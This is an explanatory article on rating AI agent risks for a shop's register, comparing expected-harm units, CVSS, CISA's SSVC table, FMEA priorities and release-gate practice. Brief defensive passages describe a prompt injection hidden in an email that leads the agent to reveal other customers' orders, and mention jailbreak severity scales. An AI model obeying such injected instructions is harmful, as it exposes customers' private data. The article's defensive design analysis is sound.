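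For the shop, this might start with the estimate that the agent gives the toxic advice once in 100,000 conversations, or ten times a year. Suppose that 30% of those customers follow the advice and that one in ten of them ends up in hospital. The expected harm is

10 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.3 hospital admissions a year

or about one every three years. For entry D, suppose the agent grants 2,000 improper refunds a year, averaging £25 each. The expected loss is £50,000.

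These numbers are easier to argue about than a 5 and a 3. An engineer can test how often the agent gives the advice, and a filter that caught nine in ten of these answers would cut admissions to 0.03 a year. The units also show the trade-off between the entries, which few managers would notice when setting a weight of 33%. Refunds would come first only if the shop valued preventing a hospital admission at less than about £167,000, leaving aside any deaths.

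The estimates can still be very uncertain. If the share of customers who follow the advice could be between 5% and 60%, and the share of those who need hospital treatment between 2% and 20%, the result ranges from one admission in a century to more than one a year. A single figure of 0.3 would hide that uncertainty as much as a composite score does. With the range, the shop can at least see what to find out next, whereas a 5 for AI severity doesn't show how sure anyone was.

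### Oxford's quantitative tiers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss risk tiers for advanced AI. In the resulting memo, Caputo and colleagues recommend defining each tier as an "X% chance of Y harm", with Y measured in lives, money or something similar. For example, they suggest that a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable, while for a relatively insignificant harm the figures might be 85% and 95%.

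Companies could then measure safeguards in the same units and choose the cheapest combination that reduces the risk to an acceptable level. The memo contrasts this with the usual practice of testing a model's capabilities, which doesn't show how likely anyone is to use them or how much damage would follow.

According to the memo, cyberattacks are the harm best suited to numerical estimates. Security specialists already have a baseline of ordinary attacks and systems for reporting incidents, and minor harms will probably appear before major ones, so forecasters can correct their estimates along the way. Other harms are much harder to quantify. The outcomes of losing control of an AI system vary so widely that their severity is difficult to estimate, and damage to fundamental rights or public information may be impossible to express as a number.

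For those harms, Caputo and colleagues would write representative scenarios. The top tier would be a scenario that happens in full, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it. If even that is impossible, they would use capability tests. They also want safety buffers, so that a system close to a boundary goes into the higher tier. The buffer should be wider where measurement is poor and for the more dangerous tiers.

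The memo sets no actual limits, and its percentages are only illustrations. It argues that the public and governments should decide how much risk is acceptable, but notes that for now the companies mostly decide for themselves. It also leaves open how to weigh a system's benefits against its risks, since people can't yet measure the benefits well enough.

### MIT's survey of experts

A survey led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland shows what such estimates look like in practice. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own.

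For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as they were. With practical and affordable safeguards, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

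The results also include an average severity for each risk, which makes it possible to see what the average leaves out:

| Risk | Average severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
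| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

The averages, 3.49 and 3.44, are nearly identical, but the experts thought dangerous capabilities much more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe. Someone who saw only the averages would have no reason to treat the two differently. The survey's website avoids this by plotting severity and likelihood on separate axes, as MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* explains. The confidence intervals also overlap a good deal, so the exact order of the five isn't reliable.

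The percentages may be too high. The experts specialise in AI risk and have no record as forecasters. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Some of the experts volunteered for the survey, and people worried about AI may be more likely to volunteer. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but these figures are hard to compare with the survey's because one tournament counted only events that killed at least 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues also caution against combining their 18 figures into a chance that at least one catastrophe will happen, since the risks overlap and nobody asked the experts to estimate that chance.

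The estimates cover the whole world, so the shop can't use them to rate its agent. They also don't show what to do first, because the survey had no questions about which safeguards would work or what they would cost.

The survey used real units but still had to choose weights. Its catastrophic level begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which equates one death with $100,000. The level below begins at roughly 100 casualties or $100 million, which equates one casualty with $1 million. The same five levels also had to cover privacy, civil rights and democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and that permanent authoritarian rule, which they class with a million deaths, might belong nearer to 100 million. They suggest a separate expert study to agree on the scale.

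## What happened in fields that relied on composite scores?

Software security teams and car manufacturers both used composite scores for years to decide which faults to fix first. Both have since moved, at least partly, to decision tables, which assign an action to each combination of ratings without calculating a score. Software security is an especially useful case because researchers could compare the scores with records of real attacks.

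### How CVSS works

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each software flaw a base score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions. Four are about how easy an attack is: whether it works over a network, whether it needs unusual conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a victim has to do something, such as click a link. Three are about damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last is whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component.

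Each answer stands for a fixed number. If the damage doesn't spread, the calculation is

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability))

base score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

In the shop's entry B, text hidden in an email exposes another customer's orders. The attacker needs no special conditions, account or click, so the four numbers are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, and exploitability is 3.89. If the analyst rates the loss of confidentiality as high (0.56), impact is 3.60 and the base score is 7.5, or High. Another analyst might rate the loss as low (0.22) because the orders reveal little about anyone, which would reduce the base score to 5.3, or Medium.

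FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, stresses that the score measures severity, not risk. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) explains that FIRST also tells organisations to consider other factors, such as financial losses and the threat of injury. The paper also cites critics who say that nobody has justified the CVSS formula with evidence or theory.

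Governments tied repair deadlines to the score anyway, which was convenient because a public US database lists a score for each known flaw. In 2019 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to fix Critical flaws in internet-facing systems within 15 days and High ones within 30. Under that order, a flaw like entry B would have a 30-day deadline if it scored 7.5 and no deadline if it scored 5.3.

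### Did high scores predict attacks?

Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, tested CVSS with a case-control study, the design that doctors used to link smoking to lung cancer. Their cases were 1,277 flaws that the security company Symantec had seen attackers use. For comparison, they repeatedly drew random samples from almost 50,000 flaws in the US database, choosing ones with the same kinds of impact as the cases. They then checked how many flaws in each sample attackers had used. The typical sample looked like this:

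| CVSS score | Exploited | Not exploited | Share exploited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium or high (6 or more) | 48 | 912 | 5% |
| Low (below 6) | 4 | 285 | 1.4% |

A team that fixed every flaw with a score of 6 or more would therefore fix 20 flaws for each one that attackers exploited. It would fix about 92% of the exploited flaws, but only because the rule covered most flaws of any kind. About three quarters of the flaws that nobody exploited also had medium or high scores.

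Allodi and Massacci conclude that fixing flaws because of a high score reduces risk very little. They compare the difference between the two rows, about 3.5 percentage points, with the 43% reduction in car-crash deaths from wearing seat belts. That comparison is unfair to CVSS, because the seat-belt figure is a relative reduction and the 3.5-point difference is absolute. In relative terms, the flaws with low scores were 72% less likely to be exploited, although this figure is based on only four exploited flaws.

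Security teams could have learned far more from checking whether criminals were selling an attack on a flaw than from the flaw's score. Allodi and Massacci also collected 114 flaws from exploit kits, which are ready-made attack tools that criminals sell to one another. Attackers had used about 76% of these flaws, compared with about 2% of the flaws that appeared only in the US database.

The study has limits. Symantec's records came from widespread attacks and would have missed many aimed at a single organisation, and FIRST has revised CVSS several times since 2013. CVSS was never meant to predict attacks, but organisations were using it to decide what to fix first, and the likelihood of an attack matters to that decision.

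### Would two analysts give the same score?

Wunder and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four flaws each. For a flaw in Google's Chrome browser, about 70% said the attack came over a network, which matches the official guidance, and 30% said it was local. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% chose local, the official answer, and 40% chose network. The confusion is understandable, because in both cases malicious content arrives from the internet and then attacks a program on the victim's own computer.

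If a flaw is as easy to exploit and as damaging as possible but doesn't spread, changing one such answer from "network" to "local" lowers its score from 9.8 to 8.4 and its rating from Critical to High. Under CISA's 2019 rule, that change would have doubled the time allowed to fix the flaw.

Analysts also disagreed with themselves. Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. More experience might not help much, because mistakes had more to do with the CVSS questions than with how long someone had used the system or how well they knew the documentation. (Some 30% had never read it.)

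The study may exaggerate how much analysts disagree overall, since Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose questions that experts had already called difficult. But they left out the questions about damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, because the answers depend so much on context. The omitted questions are the most like an AI severity rating, which also depends on context. For example, a wrong answer about cleaning products could be harmless or deadly depending on which products the customer has.

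Although about 85% of participants found CVSS inconsistent, 80% found it useful, and most still wanted to keep it. An unreliable score can still give people a common vocabulary, but that is a weak reason to base a deadline on it.

### Replacing the score with a table

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) as an alternative to scoring. An analyst answers a few questions about a software flaw, and a table matches that combination of answers to an action, such as "defer" or "immediate". *What is SSVC?*, from CERT/CC, the university's centre for handling software flaws, explains that different organisations need different tables. The software's developer has to decide how quickly to produce a patch (an update that fixes the flaw), while a hospital using the software has to decide how quickly to install the patch.

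In 2021, CISA issued an order, *BOD 22-01*, that created a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers are already using, and gave agencies separate deadlines for fixing them. *BOD 22-01* notes that a CVSS base score doesn't account for whether anyone is using a flaw in attacks.

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced both orders with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which uses a version of SSVC. Agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports. Instead, they answer four questions with two possible answers each:

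- Is the affected system exposed to the public internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws?
- Can attackers automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give them total control of the system, or only partial control?

The four answers can combine in 16 ways. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists a deadline for each:

| System and attack | Not in catalogue, partial control | Not in catalogue, total control | In catalogue, partial control | In catalogue, total control |
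| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not exposed, can't automate | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not exposed, can automate | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Exposed, can't automate | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Exposed, can automate | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and check |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the system. "Check" means the agency must also look for signs that attackers have already broken in, since a patch doesn't remove an intruder.

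The table gives an agency at most 14 days to fix any flaw in the catalogue, however reassuring the other three answers are. An average can't guarantee such a limit. CISA still sometimes lets good answers offset a bad one. For example, a flaw that gives attackers total control can wait for the next upgrade if the system isn't exposed, nobody is known to have exploited the flaw and the attack can't be automated. But this choice is visible in a single cell, so a critic can object to it without working out the effect of a weight.

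CISA dropped SSVC's questions about how important a system is to the organisation's mission and how an attack would affect public well-being, according to *SSVC just got teeth. Half the decision was never in the CVE* (Verma and Hindman, 2026). It replaced them with the question about internet exposure, which is easier to check. Two systems can now have the same deadline even if an attack on one would inconvenience an office and an attack on the other would endanger patients.

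### One flaw in the table

Verma and Hindman follow a real flaw in Ivanti Sentry, an internet-facing gateway. The flaw lets attackers run their own commands on the machine, which amounts to total control, and has a CVSS score of 10.0.

Ivanti's flaw became public on 9 June, the day before the directive, and wasn't in the catalogue at that point. On an exposed gateway, the table would give an agency 3 days if attackers could automate the attack and 14 days if they couldn't.

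CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 11 June. For an exposed gateway, the table then sets a 3-day deadline and requires a check for intruders, whether or not attackers can automate the attack. CISA set the deadline for 14 June.

An agency could also take the gateway off the public internet. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, explains that this can change the deadline. The agency would then have 14 days if attackers couldn't automate the attack, but still only 3 if they could, because the flaw is in the catalogue and gives total control.

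The CVSS base score would stay at 10.0 throughout, because it describes the flaw, not the agency's situation. CVSS also has optional scores that reflect changing threats and local conditions, but the old federal deadlines depended on the base score.

### Doubts about the directive

Agencies may not be able to patch flaws as quickly as the directive requires. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon: in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can do it in three days. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), written by lawyers, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic"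 and points out that CISA doesn't cover flaws that have no patch yet.

CISA responds that few flaws will be so urgent. At one large agency it studied, 1% of flaws had a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. This is encouraging, but it is only one agency, and Beardsley expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. Agencies are already getting short deadlines. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*, reported in October that agencies had two days left to fix flaws that could give attackers control of government web servers.

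Agencies may also lack the answers they need. Garrity writes in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA has published the necessary SSVC assessments for only 45.8% of known flaws. His company, VulnCheck, sells the missing assessments. It can even be unclear whether a system is exposed to the internet. runZero, the security company where Beardsley now works, asks whether a system still counts as protected if someone discovers a flaw in its firewall but no attacker is known to have used it.

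A table has to give some action even when an answer is missing, and the safest default is to assume the worst. For example, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, requires cloud providers to assume, without evidence to the contrary, that attackers can automate an attack.

Verma and Hindman, whose company also sells security software, object that CISA's table covers one flaw at a time, while attackers combine them. In their example, an attacker enters through a flaw in an exposed IBM web server, then uses a Windows flaw to move through the internal network. Neither flaw is in the catalogue, and they say agencies could defer both. This seems wrong for the web server, because a flaw that gives total control of an exposed system has a deadline of 14 days at most. The Windows flaw might well wait for the next upgrade, though, so their general point holds.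 Two flaws that each give only partial control would make a stronger example.

CISA also accepts that the directive concentrates on the edge of a network. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026), CISA's reason is that intruders already inside a network mostly use stolen passwords and badly configured systems, so patching is not the best defence against them.

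It is too early to judge whether the table works better than CVSS did, because agencies don't have to start meeting the new deadlines until 7 December 2026, and cloud providers that need more time can have until March 2027. The evidence so far shows that CVSS was a poor basis for deadlines, but it doesn't yet show that the table will prevent more break-ins.

### The risk priority number in manufacturing

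Manufacturers had a similar problem with faults that need no attacker. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways in which a part or a production step could fail. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often its cause arises) and for detection, where 10 means that the company is very unlikely to catch it in time. For decades, they then multiplied the ratings:

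risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Suppose a car's brakes could weaken after a warning light comes on, with ratings of 9, 2 and 5. The dashboard could also rattle, with ratings of 3, 6 and 5. The calculations are

9 × 2 × 5 = 90

3 × 6 × 5 = 90

The formula rates the failing brakes and the rattle as equally urgent. Many companies made this worse by requiring action only above a fixed score, often 100. Under that limit, neither fault would require action. A team with a score of 126 could also get below the limit by improving its inspections, even if the part failed as often and as dangerously as before. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a US trade body, was already advising against such limits in 2008.

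In 2019 AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the number with an action-priority table. They wanted one method for suppliers that sell to both American and German carmakers. They also objected that the old formula gave severity, occurrence and detection equal weight, so very different failures could have similar numbers. The new table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence and then to detection. It assigns each combination a high, medium or low priority:

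| Possible failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number | Action priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brakes weaken after a warning | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 | Medium |
| Dashboard rattles | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 | Low |
| Air conditioning cools poorly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 125 | Low |
| Brakes weaken, harder to detect | 9 | 2 | 7 | 126 | High |

The last two rows differ by one point on the old scale but are at opposite ends of the new one. If the priority is high, the team must improve its controls or write down why the existing ones are good enough. If it is medium, the team should do so, and if it is low, the team may. AIAG and the VDA stress that these are priorities for action, not measurements of each risk's size.

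With the table, an optimistic engineer can still make a dangerous fault look minor by changing one rating. If the detection rating for the brakes improves from 5 to 4, their priority drops from medium to low. Even a failure with the worst possible severity of 10 has a low priority if occurrence is 3 and detection is 4.

AIAG and the VDA argued for the table by reasoning from such cases. They didn't cite records showing that companies using it have fewer failures, so their evidence is weaker than the evidence against CVSS. But it doesn't take accident data to see that a formula is wrong if it gives failing brakes and a rattle the same priority.

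### Which lessons apply to AI?

Allodi and Massacci needed two lists for their study, one of flaws that attackers had used and one of flaws in general. Researchers have neither for most AI harms. Public databases of AI incidents cover only reported harms. Companies keep their registers private, so outsiders can't count the faults that were rated severe but never hurt anyone. Without that count, nobody can tell whether a rating of 5 predicts harm better than a rating of 2.

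Prompt injections may become an exception, because security companies could collect records of them as they have for other attacks. The shop could then check its ratings for entry B against real cases.

Outcome data can also make a single number work well. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, and its developers can compare the estimates with actual attacks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that organisations using EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based strategy needs. The history of software security is therefore an argument against setting deadlines by a score when nobody has checked whether it predicts the harm in question, but not against every score.

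CISA's table can't simply be copied for AI either, because its deadlines depend so heavily on the catalogue of exploited flaws. The closest equivalent for the shop would be to ask whether a fault has already hurt a customer. That is useful evidence for improper refunds, but for the gas it would mean waiting for a poisoning, so the shop would again need a separate rule for potentially fatal faults.

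The tests by Wunder and colleagues are much easier to transfer because they don't require data on outcomes. The shop could ask five employees to rate entries A to D separately, then ask them again a few months later without showing them their old answers. If the ratings for entry D ranged from 2 to 4, the shop would know before anything went wrong that its definitions were too vague.

Resilient Cyber, a newsletter on software security, argues that AI developers risk repeating the history of CVSS. Its main example is Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks, which is modeled on CVSS. The same jailbreak is a much smaller problem in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live systems, but Anthropic's four criteria don't include what the model can access. Companies could adjust the severity for their own systems, but the newsletter predicts that most won't, because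 most never did so with CVSS.

This seems right about how companies behave, and it would apply to the shop too. If the shop copied a supplier's severity rating into its register, it would repeat the mistake federal agencies made with base scores. The comparison is less fair to the design of Anthropic's scale, because its levels can fall as attackers' other tools improve, while a CVSS base score is meant to stay the same.

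The newsletter's author is also a founding member of AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, and suggests that a jailbreak scale belongs in it. But AIVSS starts from a CVSS score, so if two analysts disagree about whether an attack is local, their AIVSS scores will differ as well.

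## How do tiers from launch-critical to future gate a release?

CISA's deadlines are for software that people already use. The shop's agent has no customers yet, so the shop can still protect all of them from a dangerous fault by delaying the launch. For that it needs a release gate, a decision point that a product may not pass until it meets stated conditions. One way to set the conditions is to put every entry in the register in one of five tiers:

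| Tier | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Launch-critical | No release until the team has fixed the risk and retested the product, or removed the feature that causes it |
| High | Release only with an interim safeguard and a risk acceptance, which is a named person's signed decision to release with a known risk for a limited time |
| Medium | A fix after launch, by a stated date |
| Low | A place in the ordinary backlog of repairs |
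| Future | No action now, but a named trigger, such as a new tool, user group or model, reopens the entry |

These labels aren't a published standard, and no public register seems to use exactly these five, so the definitions are only one workable reading. ThinkTech's *AI Risk Register Template* uses the more familiar levels low, medium, high and critical, and sets a review schedule for each, from every six months for a low risk to weekly for a critical one.

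### One column, two questions

A column containing all five tiers mixes two kinds of rating. High, medium and low sound like measures of how bad a risk is, while launch-critical and future indicate when someone has to deal with it.

Sorting the register by tier can hide a grave risk. The purchasing feature in entry E might be the most expensive problem in the register, but its tier is "future" because a feature that doesn't exist can't harm anyone. Entry E therefore ends up at the bottom, below the spelling mistakes. The tiers that Caputo and colleagues recommend avoid this problem because they are categories of expected harm, none of which corresponds to "future", and the organisation fixes the responses to each tier in advance.

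A trivial fault can also hold up a release. Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, has a short list of faults that automatically block a release. One is a default desktop background reused from either of the last two releases.

Debian, another version of Linux, mixes the two questions in its severity scale. According to Debian's *Information regarding the bug processing system for package maintainers and bug triagers*, a bug can be "serious" simply because a release manager thinks it makes a package unsuitable for release. The lowest level, "wishlist", is for feature requests and for bugs that are very difficult to fix because of the software's design, so a damaging bug could get the lowest severity because it is hard to fix.

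Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, gives each security flaw a severity from S0 (critical) to S3 (low) and uses a separate field to show which release the flaw blocks, according to its *Security Fields, Hotlists, and Issue Access / Visibility*. If a recent change introduced a flaw of high or medium severity, software blocks the next general release, and a critical flaw blocks the earlier beta release too. But if the flaw is in a feature that is switched off, staff rate its severity as if the feature were on and the software removes the block, so the record shows both that the flaw is serious and that it can wait.

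The shop could do the same by keeping its three ratings and adding the tier as a fourth column. Once the purchasing feature had a design to assess, entry E might have an AI severity of 4 and a tier of future without contradiction. Renaming high, medium and low as "release with acceptance", "fix by date" and "backlog" would also help, because the old names would still suggest the size of a risk.

### Blocking a release without a score

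Chromium's *Release Blockers* sets out a table in which staff look up the combination of severity and number of users for ordinary bugs. Chromium goes first to a "dev" channel for early testers, then to beta and finally to stable, the version most people use. A block on one channel also delays the later ones.

| Share of users who will meet the bug | Low severity | Medium | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
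| Under 5% | No block | No block | Blocks stable | Blocks dev |
| 5 to 35% | No block | Blocks stable | Blocks beta | Blocks dev |
| 35 to 75% | Blocks stable | Blocks beta | Blocks beta | Blocks dev |
| 75 to 100% | Blocks stable | Blocks beta | Blocks dev | Blocks dev |

A critical bug blocks release on every channel, even if hardly anyone will encounter it. A risk matrix that met Cox's conditions would instead colour a very rare catastrophe green, the lowest risk rating.

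The shop rates three kinds of severity, so it needs a rule for combining them. The simplest rule is that a launch-critical rating on any scale blocks the release. The shop could treat a 5 on any scale as launch-critical. For lower ratings, the person responsible for the scale would choose a tier and write down the reason. Openlayer, which sells AI evaluation software, similarly recommends adding minimum thresholds to a composite score.

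| Entry | Deciding rating | Tier | What must be true before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, toxic gas | AI severity 5 | Launch-critical | The agent no longer advises on mixing chemicals, and the version going live has passed the test |
| B, leaked orders | Security 5 | Launch-critical | The agent can open only the current customer's orders, and a tester has tried and failed to get around this |
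| C, old chat logs | Compliance 5 | Launch-critical | The shop has no log, even in a backup, older than its privacy notice allows |
| D, improper refunds | None, with 3 on every scale | High | A limit on automatic refunds is working, and the finance director has signed a 60-day acceptance |
| E, purchasing feature | Not rated | Future | The feature is absent |

A, B and C all block the release. They tied under the maximum rule, but the tie doesn't matter at the gate because the shop has to deal with all three anyway.

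For entry A, the team has to decide in advance how much testing is enough. If 1% of conversations are about cleaning, then 3,000 realistic cleaning questions without a failure can replace the 300,000 ordinary conversations needed to show a rate below one in 100,000. But one in 100,000 was the rate before the fix, so the test would show only that the agent had improved. To show a tenfold improvement, the team would need about 30,000 cleaning questions. Or the shop could remove the feature by having the agent give a fixed reply to anything that isn't about an order or a refund. The team would have to test that too, because a customer might ask about bleach in the middle of a refund request.

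Entry A's AI severity will still be 5 after the fix, since the gas is just as toxic. If the gate depended on the rating alone, the entry would block every release, and someone would eventually lower the rating to get the product out. The tier should change instead, once the team has evidence that the fix works. Entry A could then move to the future tier, with the next model change as its trigger, because a new model could bring the advice back.

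For entry B, the team can restrict the agent's access with ordinary code in the order system. An instruction hidden in an email might still fool the model, but it couldn't reveal other customers' orders because it would have no access to them. The shop could also launch with chat only and add email later. A developer on a Debian (2013) mailing list similarly distinguished bugs that the project must fix from bugs where it can remove the affected package instead, which lets the rest of the product go ahead.

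The shop has already kept some customers' chat logs too long. Delaying the launch doesn't help those customers, so the shop should delete the logs now, whatever the release date. A new privacy notice might cover future customers, but a lawyer would have to decide whether the old promise still applies to the old logs.

Entry D has no 5, so its tier is a judgement call. High seems the best fit, and it requires an interim safeguard. Medium seems too lenient because the losses would start on the first day, and a fraudster who succeeded once could come back. Launch-critical seems too strict because the harm is mostly money and the shop can limit it. As the safeguard, a limit of one automatic refund per customer per month would work better than having staff approve refunds above £50, which wouldn't be enough because the improper refunds average only £25. Even if the limit prevented nothing, the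 shop would lose about £8,200 over 60 days, based on the earlier estimate of £50,000 a year, so the finance director would know roughly what loss they were accepting.

Entry E needs a precise trigger for reopening it. Chromium's rules for switched-off features are a good model, because staff can't treat a flaw as harmless if the feature is on for even 1% of users. The shop should therefore reopen entry E before the first trial with real customers, not at the full launch. Chromium also doesn't count a feature as off if an attacker could tamper with the check that keeps it off. The shop should therefore leave the purchasing tool out of the agent rather than instruct the agent not to use it, because a prompt injection might override that instruction. The trigger should also be in the purchasing feature's launch checklist, where the people building the feature will see it.

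### Who sets a tier, and what closes an entry?

Anyone on the Chromium team can add or remove a label that blocks a release, but they have to explain why, and release managers have the final say. Team members who are unsure should add the label, since removing it later is easier than replacing a faulty release. They shouldn't use it just to get someone to look at a bug.

Fedora has a stricter process, in which testers, developers and release engineers must reach a consensus on each proposed block, usually at a weekly public meeting, and record their reasons. If they reject a proposal, the bug keeps a label showing this, so anyone who proposes it again can see the earlier decision.

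The shop could combine the two approaches by letting anyone raise a tier but restricting who can lower one. The head of security could lower the tier for entry B, and the privacy lawyer could lower it for entry C. Entry A is harder because its owner, the product manager, also wants to launch on time. The product manager should remain responsible for the fix, but someone with no stake in the launch date should decide whether it has worked.

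An entry should stay open until its fix is in the planned release, not just working on an engineer's computer. Fedora's staff don't close a blocking bug until the fix is in both the official software repository and a release candidate, because people stop tracking closed bugs and may leave the fix out of the next build. For some upgrade bugs, they also wait until no download server can still offer the old version. The shop should likewise test the exact combination of model, instructions and filters it plans to release, and check its backups before closing entry C.

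### Who can accept a risk, and for how long?

NASA requires "clear, transparent, and definitive" formal processes for accepting risks. In a US defence policy of 2013, the level of risk determined who could accept it. According to a presentation published by NDIA (2014), a defence industry association, a programme manager could accept low and medium risks, but a more senior executive had to accept serious ones, and the head of acquisition for that part of the defence department had to accept high ones. Whoever accepted the risk had to sign before the system exposed people, equipment or surroundings to the hazard.

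For serious and high risks, a representative of the system's users also had to agree. NDIA adds that an acceptance was valid only for a particular configuration and conditions of use, and that a new acceptance could be needed if the risk increased. Both rules would suit the shop. The finance director can accept the lost money from entry D, but not on behalf of the polite customers who are treated worse than pushy ones, so the head of customer service should sign too. Their acceptance should end if the shop changes the model, because the new model might be much easier to persuade.

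Debian ties each waiver to a single release. Its release managers can tag a bug so that it doesn't block the release named in the tag, and others need their permission to add the tag. In an older guide to these tags, Debian told developers to expect every waived bug to be release-critical for the following release.

A waiver can also remain in force after the deadline that justified it has moved. Fedora may postpone treating a bug as a release blocker if someone reports it five days or fewer before the meeting that decides on the release. Ben Cotton, then a senior program manager for Fedora, proposed that such a waiver lapse if the release was delayed anyway, because the developers would then have another week to fix the bug.

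The shop also has to decide what happens when entry D's acceptance expires after 60 days. The acceptance is permanent in practice if nothing happens. The shop could have the agent automatically lose the power to grant refunds, so that somebody has to fix the fault or sign again.

Waivers need reasons as well as dates. LWN, a news site about Linux, published a complaint from someone who had found a series of Debian bugs about licence violations tagged as waived without explanation. The writer acknowledged that there might have been an announcement. Without reasons, nobody could tell whether the waivers were justified.

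### How deadlines lead to downgrades

Murphy and Matthews (2026) argue in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that teams have a strong incentive to describe risks as manageable, because a higher rating may delay the product or require more spending on safeguards. They don't measure how often this happens, but the shop's tiers illustrate the incentive. Suppose the agent fails one cleaning question two days before the launch. The team could postpone the launch, or it could count a warning message as an interim safeguard and move entry A from launch-critical to high.

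Fedora's procedure makes it harder to downgrade a serious bug so that a release can go ahead. Three groups must first agree that the bug breaks the release rules. Only then can they decide, as a separate step, whether to postpone the block because the bug came up at the last minute or would take too long to fix. A postponed bug normally blocks the next milestone. The record then shows that people knowingly released a serious bug, whereas a downgrade would suggest that the bug was minor.

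The shop's rules don't allow anyone to accept a launch-critical risk, which is stricter than Fedora's policy. The drawback is that relabelling becomes the only way to meet a deadline. Moving an entry down from launch-critical should therefore require new evidence and a senior signature. The shop could also count downgrades in the last week before each launch, since a cluster without new test results would be a warning sign.

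NASA had both a correct severity rating and a gate before it lost the space shuttle Challenger and its seven crew in January 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Since 1982 NASA had classed them as "Criticality 1", meaning they had no backup and their failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew. In July 1985, after a seal eroded in flight, NASA imposed a launch constraint. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it for six flights in a row.

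In its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the Rogers Commission found that the senior officials responsible for Challenger's launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the commission noted that the review papers for the flight didn't mention the O-ring problem. The erosion wasn't in NASA's log of anomalies from earlier flights either, because the booster project hadn't classed it as an anomaly. The commission also heard that someone had handwritten "constraint can be lifted by project manager" on the last page of the problem report.

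Mulloy seems to have followed NASA's rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research by looking for violations, but found that the actions she had picked out complied with those rules. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her account, which gives the waivers as an example. This makes the case more worrying for other organisations, because people can get the same result by faithfully following a bad waiver rule. The commission found that NASA had no system that forced every level of management to consider constraints and waivers, which is consistent with Vaughan's finding.

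NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after a piece of foam damaged its wing. A few months earlier, a large piece of foam had come loose on another flight and hit a booster. Spaceflight Now reported that managers ordered engineers to explore a redesign but didn't declare the loss of foam an "in-flight anomaly". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that the goal of finishing part of the International Space Station on time had encouraged managers to keep flying.

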